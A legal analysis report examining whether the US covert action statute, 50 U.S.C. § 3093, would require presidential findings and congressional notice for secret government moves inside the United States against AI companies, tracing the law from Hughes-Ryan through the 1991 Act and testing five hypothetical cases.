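# Why the US Covert Action Statute Would Not Reach Secret Domestic Moves Against AI Companies

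## The covert action statute and the kinds of secret action in question

In United States law, a covert action is a government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while keeping the government's role hidden. Section 503 of the National Security Act of 1947, codified as *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* at 50 U.S.C. § 3093, has governed such operations since 1991. The President may order a covert action only after setting out the reasons in a written determination, called a finding, and must report the finding to members of Congress, normally those on the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence.

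The word "abroad" matters for artificial intelligence because the leading American AI companies keep their headquarters, most of their staff and much of their computing equipment inside the United States. A government that wanted to secretly stop, copy, weaken or commandeer one of their systems could act mostly within the country. In this report, "secret domestic action" means action inside the United States against an AI company, its staff, its data centers or its models that the government keeps from the public. On the most natural reading of the statute, most such action would require no finding, and the President would have no duty under section 3093 to report it. Other laws would apply instead, and their requirements differ widely. Congress wrote the statute decades before anyone had reason to ask how it applied to AI companies, so much of the answer must be inferred from legal texts.

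### What the statute requires

The President decides whether to authorize a covert action, and must first determine that it is both necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. A President who wanted to shut down an American data center purely for public safety might meet the second condition but struggle to name a foreign policy objective.

The finding must be in writing. If the government has to act at once and there is no time to prepare one, someone must record the President's decision in writing as it is made and turn that record into a finding within 48 hours. This deadline applies to paperwork inside the executive branch, not to telling Congress. Apart from that grace period, a finding cannot approve an operation, or any part of one, that has already happened.

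Each finding must name every department or agency that may fund the action or take a significant part in it. Employees and contractors of agencies other than the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) who take part must follow the CIA's rules or written rules of their own agency. The finding must also state whether the President expects to use a third party outside the government's control, such as a foreign intelligence service or a private company, but the text does not require the President to identify it. No finding may authorize anything that would violate the Constitution or a federal statute.

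The President must then report the finding in writing to the intelligence committees, as soon as possible after approving it and before the operation starts. If the President determines that extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests make it essential to limit access, the report may go instead to the "Gang of Eight": the chairmen and ranking minority members of the two committees, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. The President must give written reasons for the restriction, provide the other committee members with a general description, and within 180 days either open the finding to them or justify the restriction again. The President may also give no prior notice to anyone, but must then give the committees a full account and the reasons for the delay "in a timely fashion," a phrase the statute does not define.

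After a covert action begins, the committees must still be told of significant changes and significant failures, and they may ask for its legal basis. They have no veto, because under the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*, nothing in the reporting rules makes their approval a condition of going ahead. In *Intelligence Oversight* (1993), the fullest account of how the law came about, former naval intelligence officer William Conner writes that the committees can use their informal influence with the President and their control of funding to change or end an operation.

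A spending restriction also enforces the finding requirement. Under the neighbouring section 3094(c), no department or agency may spend funds on a covert action until the President has signed or otherwise issued a finding. The restriction covers both appropriated funds and any funds "otherwise available" to an agency.

### From Hughes-Ryan to the 1991 Act

For most of the early Cold War, Congress asked few questions about intelligence. Senator Allen Ellender, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for intelligence spending, reportedly preferred not to learn the details of the CIA's budget because he feared talking in his sleep. In 1953 President Eisenhower authorized the CIA to organize the overthrow of Iran's elected government. DeVine (2022) notes in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, a Congressional Research Service report, that no intelligence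 committee existed at the time and no law required the President to tell Congress.

That attitude did not survive 1974, when the CIA faced scandal over its operations in foreign countries and its surveillance of Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. On December 30, eight days after the *New York Times* published Seymour Hersh's report on the domestic surveillance, President Ford signed a foreign aid law containing the Hughes-Ryan Amendment. The amendment barred the CIA from spending money on "operations in foreign countries," other than those meant solely to gather intelligence, unless the President found each one important to national security and reported it to the appropriate committees in a timely fashion. The finding requirement therefore covered only foreign operations from the start, even though domestic spying had helped bring Congress to the subject. Special committees in each house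 investigated the domestic abuses, and the Senate committee, led by Frank Church, became the best known.

The Hughes-Ryan amendment covered only the CIA, did not require a finding to be in writing, and did not apply during military operations under a declaration of war or the War Powers Resolution. Section 407 of the U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1981* (1980) removed the wartime exception, asked for notice before an operation began, and limited that notice to the two new intelligence committees, with the option of telling only the eight leaders. Erwin (2013), in *Covert Action*, another Congressional Research Service report, describes this law as a repeal of Hughes-Ryan, but the law's text only amends the earlier provision, and the finding requirement still named only the CIA. President Reagan extended the requirement to other agencies in 1981 by executive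 order, which a President can change without Congress.

The Iran-Contra affair showed how weak this arrangement was. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, testified that the President, while recovering from surgery in July 1985, had orally approved arms shipments to Iran through Israel in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon. Missiles went out in August, September and November. When John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, learned in late November that the agency had helped, he demanded a finding. The CIA's general counsel drafted one the next day, and Reagan signed it on December 5, approving the shipments after the fact and withholding notice from Congress. Another finding, dated January 17, 1986, and printed in the Los Angeles Times (1987), directed the CIA's director "to refrain from reporting this Finding to the Congress." Members of the National Security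 Council staff meanwhile diverted proceeds of the sales to the Contras, rebels in Nicaragua whom Congress had stopped funding. The committees learned of the findings only after the story became public in November 1986.

Congress wrote much of the present statute in response to those events. It banned retroactive findings because of the December 5 finding. Because the operation had used White House staff and arms-sale money, it required findings to name every agency involved and barred spending any available funds without a finding. Congress could not settle how long a President may delay notice. In December 1986 a Justice Department memorandum concluded that the phrase "timely" notice left the President "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to report. The Senate voted 71 to 19 in 1988 for a limit of 48 hours, but the House never took up the bill. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush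 wrote to the committees that when he had not given notice beforehand, he expected to give it "within a few days", and that he would rely on his constitutional powers for any longer delay.

In 1990, Bush refused to sign a new oversight bill that Congress had passed. The bill's definition of covert action included a "request" by American officials that another government or a private citizen carry out such an operation for them. Bush (1990), in *Memorandum of Disapproval for the Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991*, objected that the clause was vague enough to discourage ordinary diplomacy. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the chairmen had assured him beforehand that they did not mean to cover preliminary soundings. Congress dropped the clause from the next version, which Bush signed on August 14, 1991. The vetoed bill would have required a finding just to ask a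 company to conduct a covert action, whereas the current law requires only that the finding state whether a third party will take part.

The dispute over timing ended without being resolved. In the conference report, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (1991), negotiators from both chambers wrote that "timely" should be read as "a few days," but conceded that if the Constitution gave the President power to wait longer, no statute could take it away. Bush called the new definition of covert action "unnecessary" in his *Statement on Signing the Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (1991).

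Congress made the main later changes in 2010, when it began requiring written reasons and a 180-day review for restricted notice. The House committee had wanted to go further and let the committees, not the President, decide when to restrict a briefing. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* recounts that the House committee gave way after the White House threatened a veto. The latest amendment, in December 2023, replaced the word "section" with "subsection."

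Congress has since legislated on AI and intelligence without connecting AI to findings. The AI provisions in the intelligence part of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) cover security guidance, intelligence agencies' use of AI, and a ban on the Chinese company DeepSeek's products on the agencies' systems. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a pilot program through which the National Security Agency would share threat information with leading AI developers. The bill's AI title provides for protecting these companies as partners but does not address secret government action against them.

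### Covert, clandestine and confidential

People often use "covert" for anything secret. The law is narrower, and the difference decides whether the President needs a finding.

In a covert action the government hides its responsibility for events, while in a clandestine activity it hides the activity itself. One operation can be both. The events in a covert action may be highly visible, as in Tehran in 1953, when everyone could see that the government had fallen but not who had arranged it. DeVine's examples of clandestine activity include recruiting a foreign intelligence source and watching a site in hostile territory. If such work comes to light, the government may choose to admit it, a point that James Clapper, then a nominee for the Pentagon's top intelligence post, stressed to senators in 2007. Clandestine activity needs no finding, though other rules may require notice to Congress.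 Clapper also described clandestine work as "passive" and covert action as "active," which is a useful rule of thumb but not a strict test, since DeVine counts military cyberspace operations as clandestine.

Confidential action is more ordinary, in that the government deals openly with the person concerned but does not publish what it has done. For example, the Commerce Department can send a company an is-informed letter, a private notice that the company now needs an export license for a specified item or transaction.

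An activity is a covert action only if officials intend to conceal the government's role in it from the public. The 1991 negotiators wrote that hiding the true purpose of an activity the government acknowledges as its own does not make it a covert action. An official who admits to an order and lies about the reason for it may break other rules, but does not trigger the covert action statute.

### What there is to act against

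An AI developer is a company that designs and trains AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the largest. In training, a computer program processes huge quantities of text and other data and gradually adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs better. A working model consists of these weights and the architecture, which is the design that determines how the numbers combine.

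Weights are stored in computer files, which someone could copy or change in secret. Someone who copies the files, and has the architecture and enough computing power, can run the model without the developer. The developer may not notice, because it still has its own copy. Changing the weights can change how the model behaves, and the tampering may be hard to find because nobody can simply read a model's behavior off its weights.

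A data center is a building full of networked computers, with the power and cooling they need. Developers train their models in data centers and run them there for customers. Another company, such as a cloud computing provider, often owns the building. An order or attack aimed at a developer may therefore first affect that company, which has its own legal rights and perhaps less reason to resist.

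### Five test cases

Secret domestic action could take many forms. Five hypothetical cases cover most of the legal ground.

Case A is a confidential order to withdraw or restrict a model. The developer knows who gave the order and what it demands. Customers see only that the model is no longer available or that some of them can no longer use it. The export control letter that Anthropic received in June 2026 is a real example of roughly this kind.

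In case B, officials secretly copy a developer's model weights without disrupting its systems. They might break into its network, recruit an employee or go through the company that hosts the servers. They might want to study the model for dangerous abilities, use it themselves, or hold a copy in case the developer later refuses to cooperate. The motive matters legally because the definition of covert action excludes activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence.

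In Case C, the government sabotages a data center or a model's weights and conceals its role. It might interfere with the cooling, plant malicious software, or alter the weights so that the model fails at certain tasks. If the plan works, the developer blames a faulty part or a bad training run. Of the five cases, this one comes closest to what intelligence services do abroad under a finding.

Case D is secret compulsion. The government requires a company to work for it and forbids the company to disclose the arrangement. For instance, the company might have to adapt a model for an intelligence agency or give the government priority over paying customers for computing capacity. The company must keep the arrangement from investors, customers and all of its staff except a few executives and engineers.

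Case E is hidden influence. Officials run informants among a developer's employees, plant news stories about the company through intermediaries, or pressure individual researchers, for example over a visa or a security clearance. They aim to change what people inside or outside the company think and do, and at least some of those people will not realize that the government is involved.

All five cases take place inside the United States and target an American company. The statute might reach them if the same servers were in Ireland, or if the real aim were to cripple a foreign army that relies on the model. The cases also differ in what the company knows. In A and D, the government has to tell the company something to get what it wants, so at least one outsider could object. B, C and much of E work only while the company is unaware of the intrusion and therefore unable to challenge it.

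For that reason it is not enough to ask whether some law permits each act. Every legal regime that might apply has to answer the same questions:

- Who decides: the President, a cabinet secretary, or an official several levels down?
- What must that person determine first, and does it have to be in writing?
- Who outside the executive branch learns of the action, and do they learn before or after it starts?
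- Does a court review it, and at what point?
- May the company speak about it to its lawyers, to Congress or to the public?

The covert action statute sets demanding requirements on the first three questions but almost none on the other two. Section 3093 gives judges no role in approving an operation, has no rule on whether a company drawn into one may talk about it, and gives the target no notice or hearing. Congress designed the procedure to keep itself informed, with foreign targets in mind. If the statute did extend to an operation against a data center in Virginia, a few legislators would normally know in advance, but the data center's owner would be no better able to object.

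## The case that the statute stops at the border

The definition of covert action in subsection (e) limits section 3093 to foreign affairs, although no provision states that limit explicitly. Every duty in the section, including the written finding and the report to Congress, applies only to a "covert action," so a secret operation outside the definition triggers none of them, however drastic it is. The ban on spending money without a finding uses the same definition, so it has the same limits.

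To count as covert action under the U.S. Code, an operation must meet three requirements and fall outside a list of exclusions. It must be an activity of the United States government. Its purpose must be "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad." And officials must intend that the government's role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly." The argument that the statute stops at the border depends mainly on the second requirement.

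### Whose activity it is

The first part rules out very little. It covers every department, not only the CIA. The Senate's version of the 1991 bill also named third parties acting on the government's behalf and under its control. In its report, the Senate Intelligence Committee said these included anyone who takes direction and assistance from American personnel directly involved in the operation, or who receives significant money or equipment for it. The enacted text omits the Senate bill's wording on third parties, but this probably changes little, since a contractor who damages servers on the CIA's instructions is still carrying out a government activity.

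The Senate committee wanted each agency's part in an operation judged separately, as did the House and Senate negotiators who settled the final text. In their example, a military operation is not a covert action, but the CIA's untraceable help with it might be. The same approach would apply if a regulator openly closed a data center while an intelligence agency secretly corrupted the backup copies of a model. The regulator's openness would not exempt the intelligence agency's part, but that part would count as covert action only if it met the rest of the definition, including the requirement of an aim abroad.

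### Conditions abroad

The phrase "to influence" describes a purpose, and "abroad" describes the location of the conditions officials want to change. If officials secretly wrecked a training run in Virginia because they feared the finished model would help amateurs in the United States make a biological weapon, the danger they wanted to remove would be domestic. Foreign customers might lose a product they were waiting for, and share prices might fall in Tokyo, but these would be side effects. Almost any harm to a leading AI company would have some effect overseas, so if side effects were enough, the word "abroad" would exclude hardly anything.

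In the statute's definition of covert action, "abroad" describes the conditions the government seeks to influence, not where its officials must be. The argument therefore depends on where the government seeks effects. A rival reading relies on the same grammar to cover some acts on American soil that have foreign aims. The argument is strongest when both the target and the intended effects are inside the country.

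The Senate committee wanted the core definition "interpreted broadly," but only among operations abroad. In its report, it was explaining why it had left the words "in support of national foreign policy objectives" out of the definition. It reasoned that American interests are so wide that "any covert operation abroad" would probably serve some foreign policy objective. The committee wrote that the controlling test was the "objective features of the activity," rather than a formal link to foreign policy. A critic could infer that actual effects matter more than what officials had in mind, but in the same passage the committee described the definition as covering activities to influence conditions "overseas."

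Subsection (d) also fits this reading. It lists six factors the President must consider when deciding whether a new step under an existing finding is significant enough to report. They include the risk of deaths, the cost, the danger of exposing intelligence sources, and the risk of serious damage to diplomatic relations. None concerns the rights or property of Americans, which would be an odd omission from a law designed to cover operations against American companies.

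A more telling comparison comes from a different title of the 1991 Act, which allowed the Secretary of Defense to set up businesses as cover for collecting intelligence abroad. The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' conference report includes separate rules for any of this work done in the United States. The Pentagon had to coordinate it with the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Staff could operate in the country only as far as necessary to support intelligence activities abroad. Americans whom these businesses hired for operational or managerial jobs had to be told of the intelligence purpose in advance. Congress thus regulated secret domestic activity explicitly in this title, but the covert action provisions a few pages later contain nothing similar. That omission is weaker evidence than the statute's text, but it supports the same conclusion.

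### The link to foreign policy

The statute requires a covert action to support "identifiable foreign policy objectives." The Senate committee explained that the word "identifiable" should prevent vague or speculative statements of purpose and make officials think through the foreign policy interest beforehand instead of contriving one afterwards.

The committee called this required link to foreign policy "a limitation of covert action" more than an element of the definition. On that view, an operation that meets the definition without serving a foreign policy objective is still a covert action under the statute, but the President may not approve it.

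The requirement that a finding identify a foreign policy objective strengthens the argument that the statute stops at the border. If "covert action" included purely domestic operations, a President who wanted to disable a model solely for public safety could not sign a valid finding, because the operation would serve no foreign policy objective. The statute would forbid the operation even if every member of both intelligence committees supported it. Congress would have outlawed a whole class of domestic security operations through a clause about what a finding must contain, without the Senate committee or the negotiators mentioning it. It is much more likely that they thought the statute did not cover such operations in the first place.

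The committee's stated reasons do not support the view that Congress, after the domestic spying scandals of the 1970s, would have welcomed such a ban. The committee wrote that covert actions raise different issues from other intelligence work "because they are an instrument of foreign policy," and that advice from the committees has to stand in for the public debate that normally comes before major foreign policy decisions. A secret strike on an American company would also escape public debate, which is a good reason for Congress to consider a new law, but it does not change what lawmakers were trying to regulate in this one.

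### What the law covered before 1991

Hughes-Ryan applied to CIA "operations in foreign countries," but Presidents used the term "special activities" in the executive orders that govern the intelligence agencies. That term's definition changed in a way that matters here.

President Carter's Executive Order 12036, issued in January 1978, defined special activities as those "conducted abroad in support of national foreign policy objectives," with the government's role neither apparent nor publicly acknowledged. Under another clause, the order's provisions applied both inside and outside the United States unless they specified otherwise, so the words "conducted abroad" were a real restriction.

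President Reagan replaced Carter's order in December 1981 with Executive Order 12333, which is still in force in amended form. Its original text described special activities as those "conducted in support of national foreign policy objectives abroad." The word "abroad" now applied to the objectives instead of the activity, so the activity could apparently take place anywhere. The order applied the finding requirement to all special activities. The 1981 wording gives more support than Carter's to the argument that the present statute reaches into the United States. But a purely domestic operation would not have met either order's definition, because both required a foreign policy objective.

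By 1991, covert action had one definition in a statute and another in an executive order. According to the Senate committee, neither contained all the exceptions that agencies applied in practice, which left a "sometimes confusing list of exceptions and case-by-case determinations." Congress repealed Hughes-Ryan and wrote a single definition in its place. The Senate committee and the negotiators both said they did not mean to exclude anything previously understood to be covert action, or to include anything that was not. The House conference report describes the aim as clarification, "not to relax or go beyond previous understandings."

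Before August 1991, neither Hughes-Ryan nor Reagan's order required a finding for secret action against an American company for purely domestic ends. The lawmakers who wrote the new definition said it added nothing. On this historical argument, such action still requires no finding.

Known practice supports the first step. The Senate committee listed secret paramilitary operations, propaganda, political action and election support as the operations generally understood to be covert action. DeVine's historical examples all had foreign targets: the 1953 coup in Iran, the Bay of Pigs invasion, the secret war in Laos, support for the Solidarity trade union in Poland and the Mujahidin in Afghanistan, and the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound.

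The argument has two weaknesses. First, the earlier understanding was far from precise. The Senate committee conceded that both branches were uncertain about the outer limits of covert action, and it reported that the executive branch had narrowed the "apparent broad sweep" of Hughes-Ryan by interpretation, sometimes with Congress's acquiescence. But that uncertainty was about which foreign operations were exempt, and there is no sign that anyone thought Hughes-Ryan covered domestic operations. Second, a committee's explanation is not law. But a judge who gave such explanations no weight would still have to deal with the word "abroad" in the statute.

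Nobody in 1991 had a view on whether altering an AI model's weights was covert action, but that probably makes no difference. The older definitions depended on where an operation took place, what it was for and whether the government hid its role, not on the tools it used. Secretly corrupting a model that runs a foreign army's supply system would be recognizable as sabotage abroad, much as damaging that army's fuel depots would have been in 1975. Corrupting an American company's model to protect Americans would not be covert action under those definitions, just as damaging the company's machinery would not have been.

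### What counts as a hidden role

The third part of the definition depends on what officials intend to admit. The Senate committee wrote that in a covert action the government seeks "a form of plausible denial to the outside world." An operation can be highly secret in advance and still fall outside the definition if officials plan to acknowledge it afterward, as with many hostage rescues. Their intent is judged while the operation is under way, so if they meant to deny their role and confessed only after a leak, it was still a covert action.

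An activity the government admits to is not covert, even if officials hide its purpose. The negotiators' examples were misleading an adversary about military plans and concealing the specific objectives of an effort to sway foreign opinion.

An operation with a plainly foreign aim still falls outside the statute if the government does not intend to hide its role. Suppose the Commerce Department orders an American developer to cut off all customers in one country. The department blames a paperwork problem, but it really wants to deny that country's army a planning tool. Despite the false explanation, the order is not covert action, because the department issued it in its own name and does not deny having done so.

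An unannounced order is harder to classify, but it probably does not meet this part of the definition, at least if it is an ordinary confidential order like the one in case A. One could argue that it does if officials hope no outsider will learn of the letter, since a department that writes privately to a company has not acknowledged anything "publicly." But a signed letter on official paper gives the recipient proof of who sent it, so the sender can no longer plausibly deny it. The most important factor is how officials plan to respond if the letter comes out. If they would confirm it and decline to discuss the details, the order is confidential rather than covert.

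The result could be different for secret compulsion, case D. If officials forbid a company to reveal an arrangement and prepare to deny it, the government's role does not become public just because a few executives know about it. The Senate committee made an exception to deniability only for people inside the government who need to know. The break-in, the sabotage and the hidden influence in cases B, C and E easily satisfy the third part of the definition, because they depend on nobody tracing them to the government. When their aims are domestic, they fall outside the statute because of the word "abroad."

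### The ban on influencing American politics

Subsection (f) forbids any covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media." DeVine summarizes it as a rule that covert action cannot aim to influence the domestic environment in the United States. The statute therefore seems at first to address secret operations at home by banning them.

Subsection (f) does not reach an activity that seeks no influence on conditions abroad, because it bans only a "covert action" as defined in subsection (e). Suppose the government secretly plants articles about a powerful AI model. If it wants to turn both a foreign parliament and American voters against the model, the campaign has an aim abroad, so it is a covert action and subsection (f) prohibits it. If the government cares only about American voters, the campaign is not a covert action, and subsection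 (f) does not apply even though it looks written for such a case. Other laws may well forbid the campaign.

The wording's origin helps explain this result. Reagan's 1981 order used almost the same words in its definition of special activities, which covered only operations "not intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media." An operation aimed at American politics was therefore not a special activity, and that part of the order did not require a finding for it. Congress took the words out of the definition and made them a prohibition. The Senate committee presented the change as maintaining existing restrictions and mentioned no wider effect.

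The committee explained that subsection (f) bars any covert action with the purpose of influencing politics, policy or media in the United States, whether through events "inside or outside the United States." A defender of a broader reading can argue that this ban would be unnecessary if covert actions always concerned foreign conditions. But one operation can have two purposes. An agency might plant a story in a foreign newspaper to weaken a foreign government and also to build support at home for sanctions. Subsection (f) prohibits that combination, so the ban has an effect even if the statute covers only actions aimed at conditions abroad.

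The ban is narrow in other ways too. It concerns what officials intend, and the committee accepted that American media might report on operations meant to have their effect abroad. It also covers only certain kinds of influence. Sabotaging a cooling system, as in case C, would not normally be meant to change anyone's opinion. Secretly pressing a company's researchers to delay a model is a harder case, because "policies" could conceivably include the company's own. But the word follows "United States political processes" and "public opinion," which suggests that Congress meant public policy.

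### The exclusions

An operation that meets all three parts of the definition may still fall under an exclusion. For purely domestic action, the exclusions are a second reason the statute may not apply. They matter more if an operation inside the United States has a foreign aim, because they may then be the only reason the finding requirement does not apply.

The Senate committee explained two words that recur throughout the list. "Traditional" means customary, so an operation needs no exact precedent but must keep to the customary purpose of its kind. "Routine" support means ordinary and relatively minor help, which the committee warned must not become a "backdoor" for covert action. The committee gave examples for most of the exclusions, and nearly all of them were foreign.

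| Exclusion | What the Senate Intelligence Committee placed inside it | What it placed outside |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional counterintelligence | Running double agents; exposing a hostile service's agents | Operations to bring about major changes in a foreign power's policies |
| Traditional operational security | Camouflage; misleading radio messages during peacetime maneuvers | No example given |
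| Traditional diplomacy | Passing messages through private citizens | The secret sale of arms to Iran |
| Traditional military activities | A hostage rescue that the government intends to acknowledge | Unidentifiable troops pursuing a political aim abroad, with no intention to acknowledge them |
| Routine support to the military | Hiding equipment or renting property for an operation that the government will acknowledge | Secretly recruiting foreign nationals to help, or influencing foreign officials |
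| Traditional law enforcement | Arrests in cooperation with foreign police; destroying drugs with the host country's consent | Disrupting a criminal enterprise abroad without consent and by unlawful means |

**Intelligence collection.** The first exclusion covers activities whose "primary purpose" is to acquire intelligence. Hughes-Ryan had exempted only operations intended solely for that purpose, but the Senate committee wrote that neither the CIA nor Congress had applied so strict a test. For example, some relationships with foreign intelligence services produce intelligence indirectly and have other incidental results. The committee also had a constitutional reason for treating collection differently. Congress has clear power to refuse money for covert action or attach conditions to it, but limits on gathering information may interfere with the President's ability to use the agencies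 as "eyes and ears." The committee added that the new wording was not meant to encourage operations designed to avoid the finding requirement.

This exclusion is hard to apply to model weights, because the same files are both information and a working tool. If an agency copies a foreign developer's weights to find out what the model can do, it is acquiring intelligence. If it copies them to run the model secretly against the developer's own government, the primary purpose looks quite different, although the theft is identical. The test therefore depends on why officials want the copy, which may be hard to establish and may change once they have it.

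Agencies can also do most preparation without a finding. The committee wrote that they may plan an operation, and gather intelligence on whether it is feasible, before the President approves it. Mapping a data center's networks could count as collection or planning until someone starts to interfere with them.

The committee used Executive Order 12333's definition of counterintelligence, which is protection against spying, sabotage, assassination and terrorism by or for foreign powers, organizations or persons. Such work often affects what foreign governments believe about American military strength, and the negotiators accepted that it can influence their military plans considerably without becoming covert action. The Senate committee considered it covert action when it was designed to produce major changes in a country's foreign policies or responses with significant political consequences.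 The final conference report refers instead to major changes in "national defense policies" and to "significant military responses."

To test that line, suppose the FBI discovers a foreign spy on an AI laboratory's staff and, with the company's help, lets the spy steal a damaged copy of a model so that agents can trace where it goes. This resembles a classic double-agent operation. But if the government has altered the copy to cripple the foreign army's command system months later, the purpose goes well beyond catching spies, and the operation probably needs a finding even though it began in California.

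**Operational security and administration.** Security measures for the government's own programs are exempt if they are traditional. A secret effort to protect the Pentagon's copy of a model from theft could qualify, but an attack on a private developer would be hard to describe that way. Administrative activities are also exempt, but the Senate committee used the term to mean the pay, housing and benefits of government employees and other support for their presence, whether overseas or in the United States. That meaning doesn't cover an order to withdraw a model, even though a regulator's order to a company is administrative in everyday legal language.

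Under the 1991 conference report, military personnel must carry out a traditional military activity under the direction and control of a US military commander. The activity must take place during hostilities involving American forces, or precede and relate to them. If the hostilities have not begun, the President or the Secretary of Defense must already have approved both the activity and operational planning for the hostilities. The American role in the overall operation must also be apparent, or the government must intend to acknowledge it, but the individual activity may stay secret. For example, soldiers could cut a power line the night before an invasion and the government would never have to acknowledge cutting it, because the American role in the invasion would be apparent.

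A secret raid on an American data center would not normally fit this description. Even abroad, a military chain of command does not settle whether an operation is a covert action. DeVine reports that a former deputy director of the CIA described the bin Laden raid as a covert action carried out under military command.

The Pentagon and Congress have also disagreed about the boundary. The Senate committee treats secretly recruiting foreigners for a possible future operation as covert action, because it goes beyond routine support. The Pentagon calls such work "operational preparation of the environment" and considers it a traditional military activity. The House Intelligence Committee complained in 2009 that the Pentagon used this label wherever "the slightest nexus of a theoretical, distant military operation" might one day exist, and it raised the issue again in 2016. If officials have stretched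 the exclusion this far for foreign operations, a secret operation inside the United States might not get a finding even if its aim is foreign.

**Military cyber operations.** Congress considerably widened the exclusion in August 2018. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, a clandestine military operation in cyberspace "shall be considered a traditional military activity" under the covert action definition. The President or the Secretary of Defense must authorize the operation. It must also be part of an approved military plan or follow their direction, help deter or defend against cyberattacks, or support what the law calls "information related capabilities."

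The law describes these operations as conducted with the intent that they "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly," which is almost exactly how section 3093 describes covert action. An operation with the main feature of a covert action can therefore count as a traditional military activity if the armed forces conduct it through computer networks. The conditions from 1991 also largely no longer apply. Congress affirmed that the military may act in cyberspace short of hostilities and in places where no hostilities are occurring, and the government does not have to acknowledge any larger operation. DeVine reports that lawmakers acted because doubts about whether such operations needed a finding had been holding the Pentagon back. Instead of a finding, the Pentagon briefs the Armed Services and Appropriations committees each quarter on the previous quarter's operations.

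The 2018 definition does not specify where the targeted computers must be. Congress could have included such a limit, as it did in a related 2022 provision on defending critical infrastructure, which authorizes operations only "in foreign cyberspace." If a foreign army relied on a model running in Virginia and US Cyber Command secretly corrupted the model's weights, the operation would meet the core definition of covert action on the broader reading of "abroad." The 2018 law would probably exclude it, in which case the President would not need a finding. The operation could still be unlawful, because the same section disclaims any authorization of specific operations and separate rules limit what the armed forces may do at home. The 2018 law would be harder to apply to physical tampering with the data center's cooling system, because it covers only operations in cyberspace and the preparations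 for them.

**Law enforcement and routine support.** The statute exempts traditional law enforcement carried out by federal law enforcement agencies. The Senate committee insisted on looking beyond the agency's identity to what it does, and especially to whether the government will acknowledge it. An FBI team that searches a developer's offices under a warrant is doing traditional police work. An intelligence agency that lends the team equipment, or trains it to use the equipment, is giving routine support. If the intelligence agency used the search to influence events in another country, its part would need separate examination. A final exclusion covers routine support to other overt work by American agencies "abroad," so it does not help officials who act only at home.

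### Operations that fit no exclusion

A secret attack on an American AI company would probably fit none of these exclusions comfortably, since spies, police officers and soldiers do not customarily sabotage domestic companies. But falling outside the exclusions does not make the attack a covert action, even if it is secret and the government is behind it. The exclusions only remove operations that would otherwise count as covert action, so they matter only if the attack meets the statute's definition in the first place.

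By analogy, a customs law might tax imported wine but exempt wine for use in churches. A bottle from a local vineyard would not become taxable because its owner planned to drink it at a birthday party. The exemption is irrelevant to that bottle because the tax applies only to imports.

Suppose that the FBI, without going to any court, secretly corrupts an American company's model because a domestic fraud ring has been using it. By the Senate committee's standards, this is hardly traditional law enforcement. It resembles the committee's own example of activity outside the exclusion, in which an agency disrupts a criminal enterprise by means the law does not authorize. But that example was set "in a foreign country," where the operation could influence conditions abroad. The FBI's operation has no such aim, so it is not a covert action under section 3093, whether or not it is traditional law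 enforcement. The agents may have broken several other laws, but the statute did not require a finding.

The exclusions for law enforcement and administrative support each have a purpose even if the core definition covers only operations that aim to change something abroad. A reasonable objection is that police work happens mostly at home, so Congress would seem to have had little reason to exempt it if the definition never reached purely domestic operations. The same could be said of administrative support, which the committee expressly described as taking place partly in the United States. But American police and drug agents also work in other countries, sometimes secretly, and their operations there could affect foreign political or economic conditions. The committee's law enforcement examples come from that kind of work. Likewise, paying the salary of an intelligence officer at a desk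 in Virginia could count as part of a foreign operation if nothing exempted it.

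## The case that some secret acts inside the United States are covered

An intelligence officer can help run a foreign operation from a desk in Virginia, so the statute cannot depend on where the government's people are. The opposing reading builds on this point, holding that "abroad" describes the conditions officials want to change and does not limit where their agents act or where the thing they damage is. On that reading, a secret act on American soil would need a presidential finding if officials meant it to change political, economic or military conditions in another country.

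### Where the word "abroad" sits

The word "abroad" appears twice in the U.S. Code's definition of covert action. In the main clause, it follows "conditions" and describes where those conditions are. In the last exclusion, on routine support, it follows "other United States Government agencies" and describes where those agencies work. Congress could have written "activities abroad" in the main clause too. Hughes-Ryan and Carter's *Executive Order 12036* (1978) had both limited the activity itself to places outside the United States.

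The CIA's drone campaign in Pakistan shows why the operator's location is a poor test. *Military Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate* (Chesney, 2012) examines the boundary between military and intelligence operations, a debate named after the relevant parts of the U.S. Code. Drawing on press reports, it describes drones that the CIA commanded and Air Force crews flew from a base in the United States, and it treats the campaign as a covert operation. But the missiles landed in Pakistan, so the campaign leaves open the harder question of whether an operation can still be a covert action when its immediate target is also on American soil.

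Some people took President Reagan's 1981 order to allow covert operations at home. In *President Eases Restrictions on Gathering of Intelligence*, Lardner (1981) reported that the CIA could now mount them "in this country" if they supported "objectives abroad" and were not intended to influence American politics, policies or news media. Representative Don Edwards, a former FBI agent who chaired a House subcommittee on constitutional rights, complained that the order put the CIA "smack into secretly operating within the United States." In *Reagan Widens Intelligence Role; Gives C.I.A. Domestic Spy Power*, Miller (1981) reported that Edwards also said "Big Brother has returned" and that leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee disagreed with him.

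If Lardner read the order correctly, a covert operation in Ohio with a foreign aim was a "special activity" and needed a finding from 1981 onward. On this argument, Congress in 1991 still required findings for such operations, because it meant to preserve the existing understanding of covert action. But a newspaper's reading of the order does not show that Congress shared it. The text of *Executive Order 12333* doesn't settle the matter either. It lists "special activities" among the agencies' tasks without mentioning place, next to support activities "within the United States and abroad."

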